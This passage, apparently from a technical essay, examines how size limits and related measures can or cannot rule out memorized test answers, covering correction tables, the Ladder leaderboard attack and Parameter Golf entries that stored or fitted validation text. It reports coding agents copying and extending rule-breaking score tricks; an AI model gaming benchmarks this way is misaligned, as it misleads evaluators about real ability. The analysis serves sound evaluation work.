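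The table can be smaller still, because it has to fix 500 mistakes and any 500 will do. If the mistakes follow no pattern, the minimum is about 3,400 bits, by the rate-distortion calculation for imperfect scores. Real mistakes usually do follow a pattern, because classifiers tend to fail on the items where their confidence is low. Suppose that the 1,000 least certain items include 500 of the mistakes, and that the right class is always the classifier's second choice. The table then needs only one bit for each of these items, to record whether to switch, so the extra five points take 125 bytes.

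To rule out such a correction table, an evaluator would have to show that the submission had fewer than 4,440 bits left after storing its classifier, or fewer than 1,000 in the favourable case. The evaluator would need to know, to within a fraction of a kilobyte, the size of the smallest program that honestly scores 90 percent, and nobody can compute that size. The builder can also make room for the table by storing about 4,440 of the classifier's weights with one bit less precision each. A size bound can therefore almost never rule out a score raised by a correction table. It could do so only if the whole submission, including the classifier, were about as small as the table.

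### What happens on changed and new questions

Testing on new questions can expose a memorized table that is too small to detect by size. A plain static function gives arbitrary answers outside its list, so it should score about 25 percent on new four-option questions. Small changes to the old questions have the same effect. If an evaluator replaces one word, the hash function sends the question to different slots, and the table returns an answer unrelated to the original. An entrant can guard against trivial edits by ignoring capitalization, spaces and punctuation when hashing, but this doesn't help with reworded questions.

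A classifier topped up with a correction table is harder to expose, because the classifier still works on new items. If the table lists the items it applies to, new items go straight to the classifier, and the score falls from 95 to 90 percent. If the corrections are in a static function, the program will also change some of the classifier's answers on new items at random, which lowers the score further. A database stored in a neural network has a similar problem, because the network returns a value even for entries that don't exist. Zhou and colleagues solved this by adding a bit for every possible entry to record whether it exists, but an entrant has little reason to use space for those bits.

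With a learned static function, accuracy on new questions depends on the model. For a new question, the table returns effectively random bits, which the program decodes using codes based on the model's predictions for that question. Random bits match a codeword of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), which is close to the model's probability for that answer. The output is therefore roughly a random draw from the model's predictions. For the web addresses, where the model is nearly always right and confident, accuracy would barely fall. For the songs, it would drop from 100 percent to below the model's 29 percent.

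The fall in the score thus reflects how much the stored answers contributed, and detecting a small contribution takes many new questions. On a test of 198 questions, chance alone can easily move the score of a classifier with a true accuracy of 90 percent by four points in either direction, almost as much as the five points that the correction table added. On 10,000 new questions, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points.

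## Counting only the information that could have come from the test

An evaluator can make the size bound useful for large models by setting L to the number of bits that could have entered the submission after the test existed. Much of what a large model holds may predate the test and so be independent of it, just as a weights file finished on Monday can't contain the results of coin tosses made on Tuesday, however large the file is.

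If a base model predates the test and an entrant may add an update of L bits, there are only 2ᴸ possible submissions, whatever the size of the base model. A 15 GB model with a 100-byte update is one of 2⁸⁰⁰ possible programs, and the update is too small to hold the 28,084 bits of the MMLU answer key. The evaluator has to show that the base model is independent of the answers and that nothing except the update has changed.

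### Rip van Winkle's Razor

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) applies this idea to image classifiers whose designers had years of access to test results. It relies on the rule that a published result must be reproducible, meaning that a referee who follows a team's description of its training method obtains a network that scores about as well. The referee starts from different random weights and ends up with different final ones, so the description doesn't need to include the team's millions of weights.

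The length of the description depends on what the referee already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knows everything that was known about mathematics and machine learning when the test set was created, and nothing discovered since. The name "Rip van Winkle's Razor" comes from the tale of a man who sleeps for twenty years. This referee understands "Train with momentum 0.9", because momentum is an old technique. But Batch Normalization dates from 2015, after the test set was created, and may have become popular because it raised scores on the test. A description that uses it therefore has to explain it, and the explanation counts toward the description's length.

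Anything about the test that influences the referee's network must pass through the description. With high probability over the draw of the test, the true error of every network that the referee could build is therefore close to its test error:

true error ≤ test error + √(2 · ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (k + log₂(C/δ)) / N)

Here k is the length of the description in bits, C is the longest description allowed, δ is the accepted risk and N is the number of test items. The bound is p, so we have to find the value of p that makes both sides equal. The factor p(1 − p) makes the bound tighter when errors are rare. For 426 bits and 50,000 images, the bound allows a gap of 2.9 percentage points, while the earlier square-root formula would allow 5.5.

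Arora and Zhang worked through the calculation for ResNet-152, an image classifier with about 60 million weights, enough to store the ImageNet answer key hundreds of times. Its top-5 error, the share of images for which the right class is missing from its five best guesses, is 4.49 percent. They turned equations into diagrams and counted the bits needed to list the symbols and arrows. Batch normalization has 12 symbols and 12 arrows and takes about 100 bits. The sequence of layers takes 86 bits. They counted the English instructions at either one bit per character or ten bits per word.

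They also calculated the length with and without the methods of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its designers developed it on the 2010 data and submitted their paper before the 2012 contest began, so the referee may already have known about it.

| English counted at | Referee knows AlexNet | Description (bits) | Bound on true top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per character | Yes | 426 | 7.39% |
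| 10 bits per word | Yes | 556 | 7.89% |
| 1 bit per character | No | 729 | 8.49% |
| 10 bits per word | No | 1,032 | 9.49% |

The same figures rule out stored answers. If we adapt the earlier formula for imperfect scores to allow five guesses per image, storing enough information about the answers to reach a top-5 error of 4.49 percent takes about 350,000 bits, more than 300 times the length of the longest description in the table.

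### How far to trust the description

The bit count depends on judgement. The rate of one bit per character comes from modern language models that compress Wikipedia text, but a referee asleep since 2012 has no such model to decode the message. The training data of a later model would also include papers about ImageNet. The rate of ten bits per word assumes a vocabulary of 875 words, the size of a simplified English used in aircraft maintenance manuals. Arora and Zhang list part of an equivalent vocabulary for deep learning and leave the rest to future work.

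These choices have a limited effect on the bound because the gap grows only with the square root of the length. If the true length were twice the highest estimate, the bound would rise from 9.49 to about 12.4 percent. At ten times that estimate, the bound would be about 29 percent, compared with a top-5 error of 99.5 percent for random guessing.

A more serious weakness is that the bound applies to the network the referee builds, not to the team's file. A team that hid a table of test answers in its weights could publish the same 426-bit description as an honest team. Others would discover the fraud only if they trained a new network from the description and got a higher error.

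The description must also be complete, and small errors matter. Arora and Zhang's worked example sets the basic number of channels in ResNet-152 to 32, but their full description sets it to 64. A referee who used 32 would build a narrower network, which might not reach the claimed score.

The method is also hard to apply to current language models. The ImageNet training images were available to everyone, so the referee could have them without learning anything about the test. Language models train on web text, much of it collected after well-known tests appeared. The sleeping referee doesn't have that text, so the description would have to include it and would run to terabytes.

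### Thirteen trained parameters

An evaluator who can examine the update itself doesn't need a referee. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, adapted a language model with an update of just 26 bytes. Their method, TinyLoRA, is an extreme form of the LoRA adapters whose capacity Tan and colleagues measured. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

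where U, Σ and V describe the dominant directions of W, the matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many layers can share the same numbers, so the total can be as low as one.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on 7,500 school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. With 13 trained parameters of 16 bits each, the model solved 91 percent of the test problems. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83 percent with an update of the same size. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to absorb every detail of a written solution, while a reward carries at most one bit per attempt.

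GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If we treat the base model as fixed before the test, the square-root formula with L = 208 bits allows a gap of 23.6 percentage points between score and true accuracy at 95 percent confidence, so a score of 91 percent guarantees a true accuracy of about 67 percent. Calculating directly with the binomial distribution raises this guarantee to about 72 percent, because scores near 100 percent vary less than the square-root formula assumes. An adapter with a true accuracy just under 72 percent would score 91 percent with a probability of at most about 2⁻²¹². There are 2²⁰⁸ possible adapters, so the chance that any adapter with a true accuracy that low scores 91 percent is below 5 percent.

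This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the untrained model already did about as well or better. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76 percent, but a table lists it as 88.2 percent, a figure from another study. The same table gives 76.0 percent as the score of a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. The adapter therefore added either 15 points or about 3.

In both cases the update is too small to be a correction table. A gain of 15 points is 198 problems, so the update has about one bit per problem to record which answers to change and what to change them to. A gain of 3 points is about 37 problems. Marking them takes roughly 120 bits, even if the table could correct any 37 of the model's mistakes. That leaves little more than 2 bits for each numerical answer.

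The bound doesn't cover answers that were already in the base model. Qwen2.5 was released about three years after GSM8K, so its training text may have included the test. If it had memorized the answers but didn't normally use them, a single bit in the adapter could be enough to make it use them. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar examples. In their experiments, Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed 500 to reach 85 percent.

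They also offer a more innocent explanation, that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this view. In its experiments, an adapter with less than half a percent of the model's parameters, trained on only 100 problems, matched the accuracy of a model trained by reinforcement learning. But we would expect a small update whether the base model already contained a skill or the answers.

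### Choices that add bits

The 26 bytes specify the adapter only if everything else needed to interpret the 13 numbers is fixed in advance. This includes the random matrices, the number of dominant directions and how layers share parameters. If an entrant used test scores to choose the matrices' seed from all 32-bit seeds, the choice could add as many as 32 bits, which would raise the allowed gap from 23.6 to 25.3 points.

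The learning rate sets the size of the training steps. For each update size, Morris and colleagues tried seven rates and kept the one with the best average over three random seeds. This choice adds nothing to the 208 bits, because every learning rate leads to one of the same 2²⁰⁸ adapters.

An evaluator who trusts the training record can count just the information that came from the test. If the adapters learned only from the training problems, and the researchers used the test only to choose among seven rates, then at most log₂(7) ≈ 2.8 bits came from the test. The evaluator can then use 2.8 bits in the formula instead of 208.

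| What the test could have influenced | Bits | Allowed gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 parameters | 208 | 23.6 |
| The choice among seven learning rates | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 3.4 |

*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2016) gives a related limit on the average inflation of a score. The limit depends on the *mutual information* I between the choice of what to report and the chance variation in the results, which measures how much information one gives about the other. For a score on n right-or-wrong items, the average inflation is at most √(I/(2n)), with I in nats. Choosing the best of seven learning rates can therefore inflate a score on 1,319 problems by at most 2.7 points on average. This inflation is small compared with a gain of 15 points, but it could explain most of a gain of 3.

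If the test had no influence on the update, the update's size doesn't matter. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), adapters with similar scores on held-out data received similar guarantees even when their description lengths differed by a factor of a thousand. Size is useful only when the evaluator can't be sure that the held-out data wasn't used to make the update, or when the guarantee comes from the training data.

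Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculated such guarantees from training data. They first trained a large adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it and rounded the small adapter's parameters. Only the final update counts towards L, no matter how complex the search that found it was. The small adapters kept 84 to 97 percent of the large ones' performance.

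In tests on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy. It was 9 to 51 percent above the accuracy of the base model, so these guarantees do show an improvement from training. Like the GSM8K calculation, the guarantees assume that the base model is independent of the problems used to calculate them.

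### A network that never sees the answers

A network can be large enough to store the test answers and still have no way to obtain them. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes such a system, CompressARC, built for the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "shift every object one pixel to the right", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

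CompressARC's network has 76,000 parameters. At 3.5 bits per parameter, training could store about 266,000 bits in it. A 10 × 10 grid in ten colours takes at most 332 bits, so the network could hold 800 solutions of that size, twice the number of puzzles in the public evaluation set. A bound based on the network's size therefore can't rule out memorization.

For each puzzle, CompressARC starts with fresh random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, with the solution removed. The network learns to turn random numbers into the visible grids. Training minimizes the bits needed to specify those random numbers plus the bits needed to correct the network's output. The missing grid can take any value during training, and the network's output there becomes the answer. Liao and Gu expected the shortest description of the visible grids to continue the rule correctly. With two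 guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75 percent of those in the benchmark's training set.

The weights are never exposed to a solution, so their size is irrelevant. Information about the answers could still enter through the program code. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to help design the network, for example by making it treat rotated or recoloured puzzles alike. These design choices are valuable, since an ordinary image network trained under the same conditions solved only 0.75 percent of the evaluation puzzles. They are also general, and an evaluator can read the code to check that it contains no stored grids, which is much easier than searching 76,000 trained weights for hidden answers.

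The argument depends on the evaluator controlling what the program can access during the run. If the program had network access or the puzzle file still included the solutions, the small number of training examples would prove nothing.

### What repeated scores reveal

An entrant who never sees the answer key can still learn something about it from each reported score. On a yes/no test, an entrant can change one answer and resubmit. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for every question, the entrant can learn the whole key.

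A score on n equally weighted items can take n + 1 values, from 0 to n correct, so it carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits. For MMLU, this is 13.8 bits per score. An entrant who initially knows nothing about a random answer key the size of MMLU's needs at least 2,038 scores to learn all of it, and about 1,400 to learn enough to score 90 percent. More detailed feedback leaks information faster. For example, separate scores for MMLU's 57 subjects can carry up to 453 bits per submission.

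The same count gives a guarantee about new questions. After k scores there are at most (n + 1)ᵏ possible histories. If the entrant's method makes no random choices, each history leads to one particular next submission. Applying the union bound to all of them gives

test accuracy − true accuracy ≤ √((k · ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The formula doesn't include the submission's size, so the submission can be any size if the scores were the only source of information about the test. With 10,000 items and 95 percent confidence, the allowed gap is 6.9 percentage points after 10 scores and 21.5 points after 100.

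This reasoning comes from *adaptive data analysis*, the study of what happens when researchers choose their next analysis based on earlier results from the same data. The field began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved the general form of the counting argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Suppose an analysis chosen without looking at the data is misleading with probability at most β. If an earlier step with M possible outputs influences the choice, the probability is at most M · β. Over several steps, the numbers of possible outputs multiply, so their bits add.

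Dwork and colleagues designed two ways of reusing a test set safely. The first applies this counting argument. Researchers ask yes/no questions about the test data, such as whether a predictor reaches a certain accuracy, and if most of their results hold up, a short description is enough to record all the answers. The second uses *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single item in the data can affect an output. Researchers submit a result obtained from their training data. If the test data agree with it, they receive only a one-bit confirmation; otherwise, they receive a number with random noise added.

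*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates an attack on ordinary leaderboards. The attacker submits random lists of yes/no answers, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and combines them by majority vote on each question. The vote adds up the small advantage that each of these lists has over chance. The final score's margin above 50 percent grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of lists submitted and n is the number of questions. We estimate that 400 random lists on a 4,000-question test would produce a score of about 57 percent without any knowledge of the questions. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the combined list scored about 50 percent on questions that the leaderboard didn't use.

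Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, the reported score can change only about a hundred times, however many submissions there are. By their formula, the full record of scores reported for 1,000 submissions then takes at most about 1,900 bits, compared with up to 13,300 bits for 1,000 ordinary scores on 10,000 items.

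Real entrants seem to extract far less information than these limits allow. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle photo-rating contest and found little overfitting even with the ordinary leaderboard. Arora and Zhang cite a study of about a hundred Kaggle contests that also found little overfitting. Models had higher error rates on new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but the increase was similar for models older than ImageNet, which suggests that the new images were harder.

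Rip van Winkle's Razor can help explain why the leak is so small. A thousand scores on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images could carry 15,600 bits. But if a network is trained from the designers' description of ResNet-152, anything they learned from such scores can affect it only through that description, which takes at most 1,032 bits.

### Information that helps on new questions

The measures so far set an upper limit on what a submission could have learned from a test. *Excess Description Length* instead measures how much of what a model learned from its training data helps it to predict new data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it using the prequential code that Blier and Ollivier's Alice used to send labels to Bob. The model encodes each training label before learning from it, and the bits add up. From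 this total, Donoway and colleagues subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new labels:

EDL = Σ (bits for training label i before learning from it) − n · (average bits per new label after training)

Suppose 1,000 labels take 1,300 bits to send while the model is learning, and the finished model needs 0.9 bits for each new label. The excess is then 1,300 − 900 = 400 bits.

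Excess Description Length is close to zero when the labels are random. A thousand random four-option labels take about 2,000 bits to send. A model can memorize them all, but sending each new label still takes at least 2 bits. The capacity measurements described earlier would count the 2,000 memorized bits, while Excess Description Length leaves them out. A low value therefore doesn't show that a model has stored no answers. The value can even be negative if memorizing the training labels makes the model worse at predicting new ones.

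Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to distinguish training that brings out an ability the model already has from training that teaches a new one. They report that small adapters begin to fall behind full training at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when the model already has the ability, and at 1 bit or more when the ability is new. Teaching a model a related skill beforehand reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

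These results fit the idea that TinyLoRA's 13 parameters brought out something already present in Qwen, although the analysis covers only supervised training and TinyLoRA used reinforcement learning. Excess Description Length also doesn't distinguish understanding from memorization or pattern matching. If the base model had memorized both the training problems and the test, it would need few bits for either, and its Excess Description Length would be as low as that of a model that could already solve the problems.

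## Contests that charge for size or cap it

Contest organizers can penalize size, so that every byte of a submission counts against its score, or they can set a cap and ignore size below it. Either rule limits how many answers a submission can hold. With a size penalty, storing an answer helps only if the gain outweighs the penalty for the added bytes, whereas a cap lets entrants fill any spare space with answers at no penalty.

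### The Hutter Prize

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter launched a contest that charges for size in 2006. Entrants now compress enwik9, a public file with the first billion bytes of a Wikipedia snapshot. Under the rules of the Hutter Prize, each entrant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into an archive. The archive is itself a program, and it must recreate the file exactly without any input. An entry's size is

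S = bytes in the compressor + bytes in the archive

and the smallest S wins.

Command-line options add their length to S. An entrant may also submit the decompressor as a separate program. Its size counts twice, or once if it is the same program as the compressor. Standard libraries for tasks such as reading files don't count toward S, but the programs may not use a network, a dictionary or any other outside data. They can run for about 50 hours on the test machine, with 10 GB of memory and no graphics processor.

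The Hutter Prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* explains that the decompressor has to count because an entrant could otherwise submit an empty archive and a 1 GB "decompressor" that prints enwik9. The compressor also counts, because without that rule an entrant could prepare the archive by hand or on a supercomputer and submit a "compressor" that just prints it.

These rules barely penalize honest entrants. The winning entry in 2017, for an earlier 100 MB version of the task, had an archive of 15,242,496 bytes and a decompressor of 42,448 bytes.

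It also matters that the contest counts a byte of program the same as a byte of compressed data. If a byte of program counted half as much, the best strategy would be to put the whole file into the program. When both count equally, moving data from one to the other gains nothing, so the contest doesn't need a secret test. Entrants may tune their programs to enwik9 as closely as they like, even if the programs fail on every other file.

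Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the current record of 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. The record is 5 percent below the 2019 starting point and earned them 7,950 euros. The next winner has to get below 109,685,197 bytes, a 1 percent improvement.

### A cap of 16 megabytes

OpenAI ran the Parameter Golf contest from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants trained small language models whose code and compressed weights could total at most 16,000,000 bytes. Training could last up to ten minutes on eight H100 processors, and evaluation another ten. Entrants submitted their work as *pull requests*, which are proposed additions to a public code repository that anyone can comment on.

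The score was the number of bits per byte (BPB) that the model needed to encode a fixed, public validation text taken from web pages. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, give the formula as

BPB = −Σ log₂(pₜ) / (bytes in the text)

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position t. Lower is better, and OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244. The text has 151,074,309 bytes, according to anmarhindi (2026), in *Record*, and an organizer used the same count in an audit. At the starting score, the encoded text would take up 23.1 MB.

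In this contest, the validation text is also the answer key, because the model has to predict each token in it. The score counts only the bits needed to encode that text, so a 15.9 MB submission has no disadvantage against a 5 MB one.

### Paid prefixes

A contest FAQ hosted by Mintlify let entrants use training data during evaluation only if they would "pay for those bits within the 16MB limit". In March, *SOTA Attempt* (spokane-way, 2026) applied the same idea to the validation text. The submission included 8.75 MB of that text in compressed form, called a "paid prefix", and averaged a score of 1.0238 over three training runs.

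spokane-way reported that the prefix covered 12.9 million tokens, or 20.8 percent of the validation set. Wherever a stored token matched the text, the program recorded a loss of zero bits, as if the model had given that token a probability of 1. The remaining 7.2 MB held the code and a seven-layer model that had not been trained on the validation text. If the covered part was about as hard to predict as the rest, that model would have scored about 1.29 by itself, worse than OpenAI's starting model.

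In *Record*, a second entrant, ibarrajo, combined a stronger model with a smaller prefix, which stored 6.2 million tokens, 10 percent of the set, in 4.24 MB. The score fell from 1.1924 to 1.0539, but the prefix accounts for only part of the improvement. Zero loss on 10 percent of the text would lower 1.1924 to about 1.073. The rest came from sliding-window evaluation, which gives the model more of the preceding text when it predicts each token.

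The organizer 0hq rejected spokane-way's entry as a record because Parameter Golf was supposed to measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and adding the prefix amounted to training on the validation set. 0hq wrote that the method would make some sense in a text-compression contest, because a good model should compress the text better than an entrant could by storing it. 0hq offered to keep the entry outside the record rankings as an example of an invalid approach, but refused to do the same for a later entry by ibarrajo.

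Another organizer, cocohearts, answered ibarrajo's 1.0539 entry with a general ban on validation tokens. Entrants had to train and load their models as if they had no access to the validation set.

The cap alone could not have prevented this. It was too small for the whole validation text by any method that entrants had, but it left room for partial memorization. At the density of ibarrajo's prefix, 16 MB would hold 38 percent of the text.

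### What the prefixes would have cost under a charge

Suppose the organizers had instead added each submission's size to the size of the encoded text, as the Hutter Prize does. An entrant stores x bytes of the text at s bits per byte, and the model would otherwise have needed m bits per byte for them. The total then changes by

x · (s − m) / 8 bytes

so storing the text helps only if s is smaller than m. Under a cap, the cost of storage disappears from the formula, and the entrant keeps the whole saving of x · m / 8 bytes.

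ibarrajo's prefix covered about 15.1 MB of text. Storing it in 4.24 MB took 2.25 bits per byte, while the model with sliding-window evaluation needed about 1.17. The prefix therefore saved 2.2 MB of encoded text and would have made the total 2.0 MB larger. spokane-way's prefix saved about 5.1 MB at a cost of 8.75 MB, a net loss of 3.7 MB.

We can calculate the same total for other entries. The best score that OpenAI verified before the deadline was 1.058. In *Non-record*, McClendon (2026) measured 2.0319 for PPM-D, a classical compression method that needs no trained weights and predicts each byte from counts of which bytes followed the same few preceding bytes earlier in the text.

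| Submission | Size (MB) | Encoded text (MB) | Total (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| spokane-way, with prefix | 15.9 | 19.3 | 35.3 |
| spokane-way, prefix removed (estimate) | 7.2 | 24.4 | 31.6 |
| ibarrajo, with prefix | 16.0 | 19.9 | 35.9 |
| ibarrajo, prefix removed (estimate) | 11.7 | 22.1 | 33.8 |
| Best verified entry, if it fills the cap | 16.0 | 20.0 | 36.0 |
| PPM-D alone | Below 0.1 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

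Counting model size in the score would have removed the reason to add a prefix, but it would also have changed which legitimate entries win. The best verified entry would lose to spokane-way's small model without its prefix and would beat a method with no trained weights by only 2.4 MB. On 151 MB of text, most of a 16 MB model takes up more space than it saves.

A longer test would correct this for models but not for stored answers. Without its prefix, ibarrajo's submission is about 4.5 MB larger than spokane-way's but needs about 0.12 fewer bits per byte, so its total would be smaller on a text of more than about 300 MB. A prefix saves the same amount however long the text is, because it helps only with the part it contains.

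An entrant could also have compressed the prefix more efficiently. If the submission's own model compresses the text, s equals m, and storing the text leaves the total unchanged under a charge. Under a cap, this method would have nearly doubled the benefit of ibarrajo's 4.24 MB. The prefix could then have covered 19 percent of the text and brought the score to about 0.95, if the program could decode it within the ten minutes allowed for evaluation.

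### Memory that fills up during the test

Other entrants found a way to use far more memory than the cap allowed. Their programs started with an empty table, called an *n-gram cache*, and filled it during evaluation. After scoring a stretch of validation text, the program counted how often each token had followed each short run of tokens. When the same run came up again, the program raised the probability of the tokens that had followed it.

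*Podracing* (newjordan, 2026), an entry of 25 March, looked up the last four tokens in a cache and gave the cache's predictions a weight of 20 percent and the model's 80 percent. The score fell from 1.1202 to 1.0461. The cache had about 4.2 million slots, which at four bytes each would have exceeded the 16 MB cap by themselves, but none of it was in the submitted files.

Learning from earlier test text can be legitimate. The Hutter Prize's FAQ recommends it as a way to use a large network without adding its weights to the submission's size. As with Blier and Ollivier's prequential code, the decompressor can repeat the learning because it has already recovered all the earlier text. Only the computer it runs on limits how much the network can store this way.

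The organizer valerio-oai liked newjordan's idea and called it "directionally legal", but closed the entry because it lacked training logs and seemed to use training data during evaluation. valerio-oai was also concerned about the cache because the program calculated the blended probability only for the token that actually came next, which a program generating text could not know.

This shortcut is harmless if the probabilities of all possible tokens would add up to 1, but nobody can check this when the program calculates only one of them. If a text uses four equally likely tokens, a correct model gives each a probability of 0.25 and needs 2 bits per token. A faulty program that gives 0.5 to whichever token comes next would report 1 bit per token, although it predicts the text no better and its probabilities add up to 2.

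Within two days, much lower scores appeared. In *Record*, himanshudongre (2026) noticed that the score depended heavily on how full the cache was. It was 1.15 on the first of 63 chunks of text, when the cache was empty, and 0.12 on the last. The entry therefore went through the text twice, using the full cache to rescore the early chunks, and scored 0.1434 overall.

Another participant objected that the cache by then contained text that came after the chunks being rescored. himanshudongre replied that the model's weights never changed and the cache held only word counts, and compared the second pass to rereading a book's first chapter after finishing the book. The comparison doesn't help if the task is to predict the first chapter, because a decompressor that hasn't yet recovered chunk 1 can't have a cache built from chunk 63. valerio-oai closed the entry, saying its second pass evaluated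 tokens it had already trained on.

*Return to the Competition*, by a participant named Maio, reports that on 27 March the organizers banned all n-gram caching, including in existing entries. Maio lost a score of 0.9642. By then, GitHub's *Pull requests* (2026) listed an entry with a score of 0.00000035, which amounts to 53 bits, or less than seven bytes, for the whole validation text.

The size of a submission is a quick check on such scores. If a score is valid, the submission and the encoded text together completely describe the validation text. An entry of at most 16 MB that needs only 53 more bits would have to contain practically all the information in the 151 MB of text. himanshudongre's submission was 13.4 MB, and a score of 0.1434 adds 2.7 MB, for a total of 16.1 MB, about half the smallest total in the table above. Nobody can prove that such a short description is impossible, but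 an improvement this large is a good reason to look for an error.

### Fitting the answers before scoring them

After the ban, some entrants turned to SLOT, a method that adjusts a small set of extra parameters for each window of text while the main model stays fixed. Maio's submission used 1,536 extra parameters for every 96 tokens. It adjusted these parameters on those tokens for 48 rounds, then used them to score the same tokens. The average score was 0.7406, compared with 1.1229 for Maio's best entry without SLOT.

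The extra parameters had more than enough capacity to memorize the answers. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, 96 tokens contain at most 960 bits, so each parameter would need to store less than two thirds of a bit. The program created these parameters during evaluation, so they took no space in the submission. The check on total size would hardly have caught this entry, because a score of 0.7406 and a full 16 MB submission give a total of 30 MB, only slightly below the smallest total in the table.

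In a more direct test, participants changed one of the tokens to be predicted. The predictions at other positions changed too, which showed that the program was using the answers. Maio estimated that about 95 percent of the gain disappeared when the method could learn only from tokens it had already scored. His figures suggest that all of it did, since the restricted version scored 1.1775, worse than the 1.1602 of the model without any adjustment.

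Maio wrote that tuning during evaluation becomes memorization of the test set at some point, but that he didn't know where. The order of scoring and learning answers this clearly, because a program that scores a token before learning from it can't have memorized that token during the test.

anmarhindi lists four conditions that entrants used to judge whether a score was valid:

- Each prediction depends only on earlier text.
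- The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1.
- The program fixes its prediction before it sees the answer.
- It goes through the text once, from beginning to end, and scores each token once.

Together, these conditions ensure that a decompressor could rebuild the text from the submission and the encoded bits. The Hutter Prize doesn't have to check them separately, because each archive must recreate the file. If an entrant's probabilities relied on text that the decompressor didn't yet have, the output would be wrong. In Parameter Golf, by contrast, the program had access to the validation text and only reported a number.

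### Invalid probabilities and a wrong byte count

In late April, a group of entries combined language models with PPM-D and reported scores between 0.90 and 1.014. A language model predicts whole tokens, while PPM-D predicts bytes, so the entrants had to convert token probabilities into byte probabilities. They did this by dividing each token's log-probability evenly among its bytes. In *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, leon2k2k2k showed why this fails and credited another participant with the argument.

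Suppose two tokens of two bytes each begin with "a" and have a probability of 0.25 each, and a one-byte token "b" has a probability of 0.5. Dividing each token's log loss evenly among its bytes gives the first byte of each two-byte token a probability of 0.5, the square root of 0.25. The letter "a" then has a total probability of 1 and "b" has 0.5, which add up to 1.5.

leon2k2k2k, who had submitted one of these entries, scored the same model and the same PPM-D settings in two ways. With the faulty conversion, adding PPM-D improved the score from 1.0834 to 1.0324. With correct byte probabilities, it made the score worse, at 1.1214. Other valid combinations did help a little. anmarhindi used PPM-D only where it was almost certain of the next byte, and reported a gain of 0.034.

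anmarhindi's own entry had a different error. The text had been rewritten with special markers for capital letters, and the program counted the markers as part of the text. It divided the total cost by 164,594,398 bytes instead of 151,074,309 and reported 0.9796. Another participant, codemath3000, found the mistake from the logs. The corrected score was 1.0672, no longer a record, and anmarhindi published the correction with the original logs.

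### How OpenAI reviewed the entries

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants. Hundreds arrived on some days, too many for the organizers to read, so they built a triage tool based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to flag entries for human review. They also reran every entry on the record leaderboard. A new record had to beat the previous one by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show that the improvement was unlikely to be chance.

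Most participants used coding agents, which made invalid ideas spread faster. OpenAI found that when an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further.

The organizers allowed some learning during evaluation. They accepted an entry by samacqua that scored each chunk of text before training on it and reset the model at the start of each new document. The cap still didn't count what such a model learned, but a decompressor could reproduce the score.

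Paudel and Sheshappanavar collected 2,037 pull requests and found 61 verified leaderboard entries. By the deadline, the verified record had fallen 13.6 percent, from 1.2244 to 1.058. OpenAI later accepted an entry from 1 May with a score of 1.057. A few entrants reported scores below 1.0, but none was verified. In the first days of the contest, spokane-way's prefix had reached 1.0238 with a model worse than the starting one, so 8.75 MB of stored text lowered the score more than six weeks of legitimate work by the whole field did.

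The two researchers excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 from their analysis because they suspected leaked validation data. That cutoff kept the PPM-D entries with invalid probabilities, whose lowest score was 0.90. Mixing in n-gram predictions was associated with a gain of 0.080 even among strong submissions, far more than any other technique. Faulty scores may explain part of that gain, since entrants reported nearly all the scores in the analysis themselves.

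### Gwern's case against charging for size

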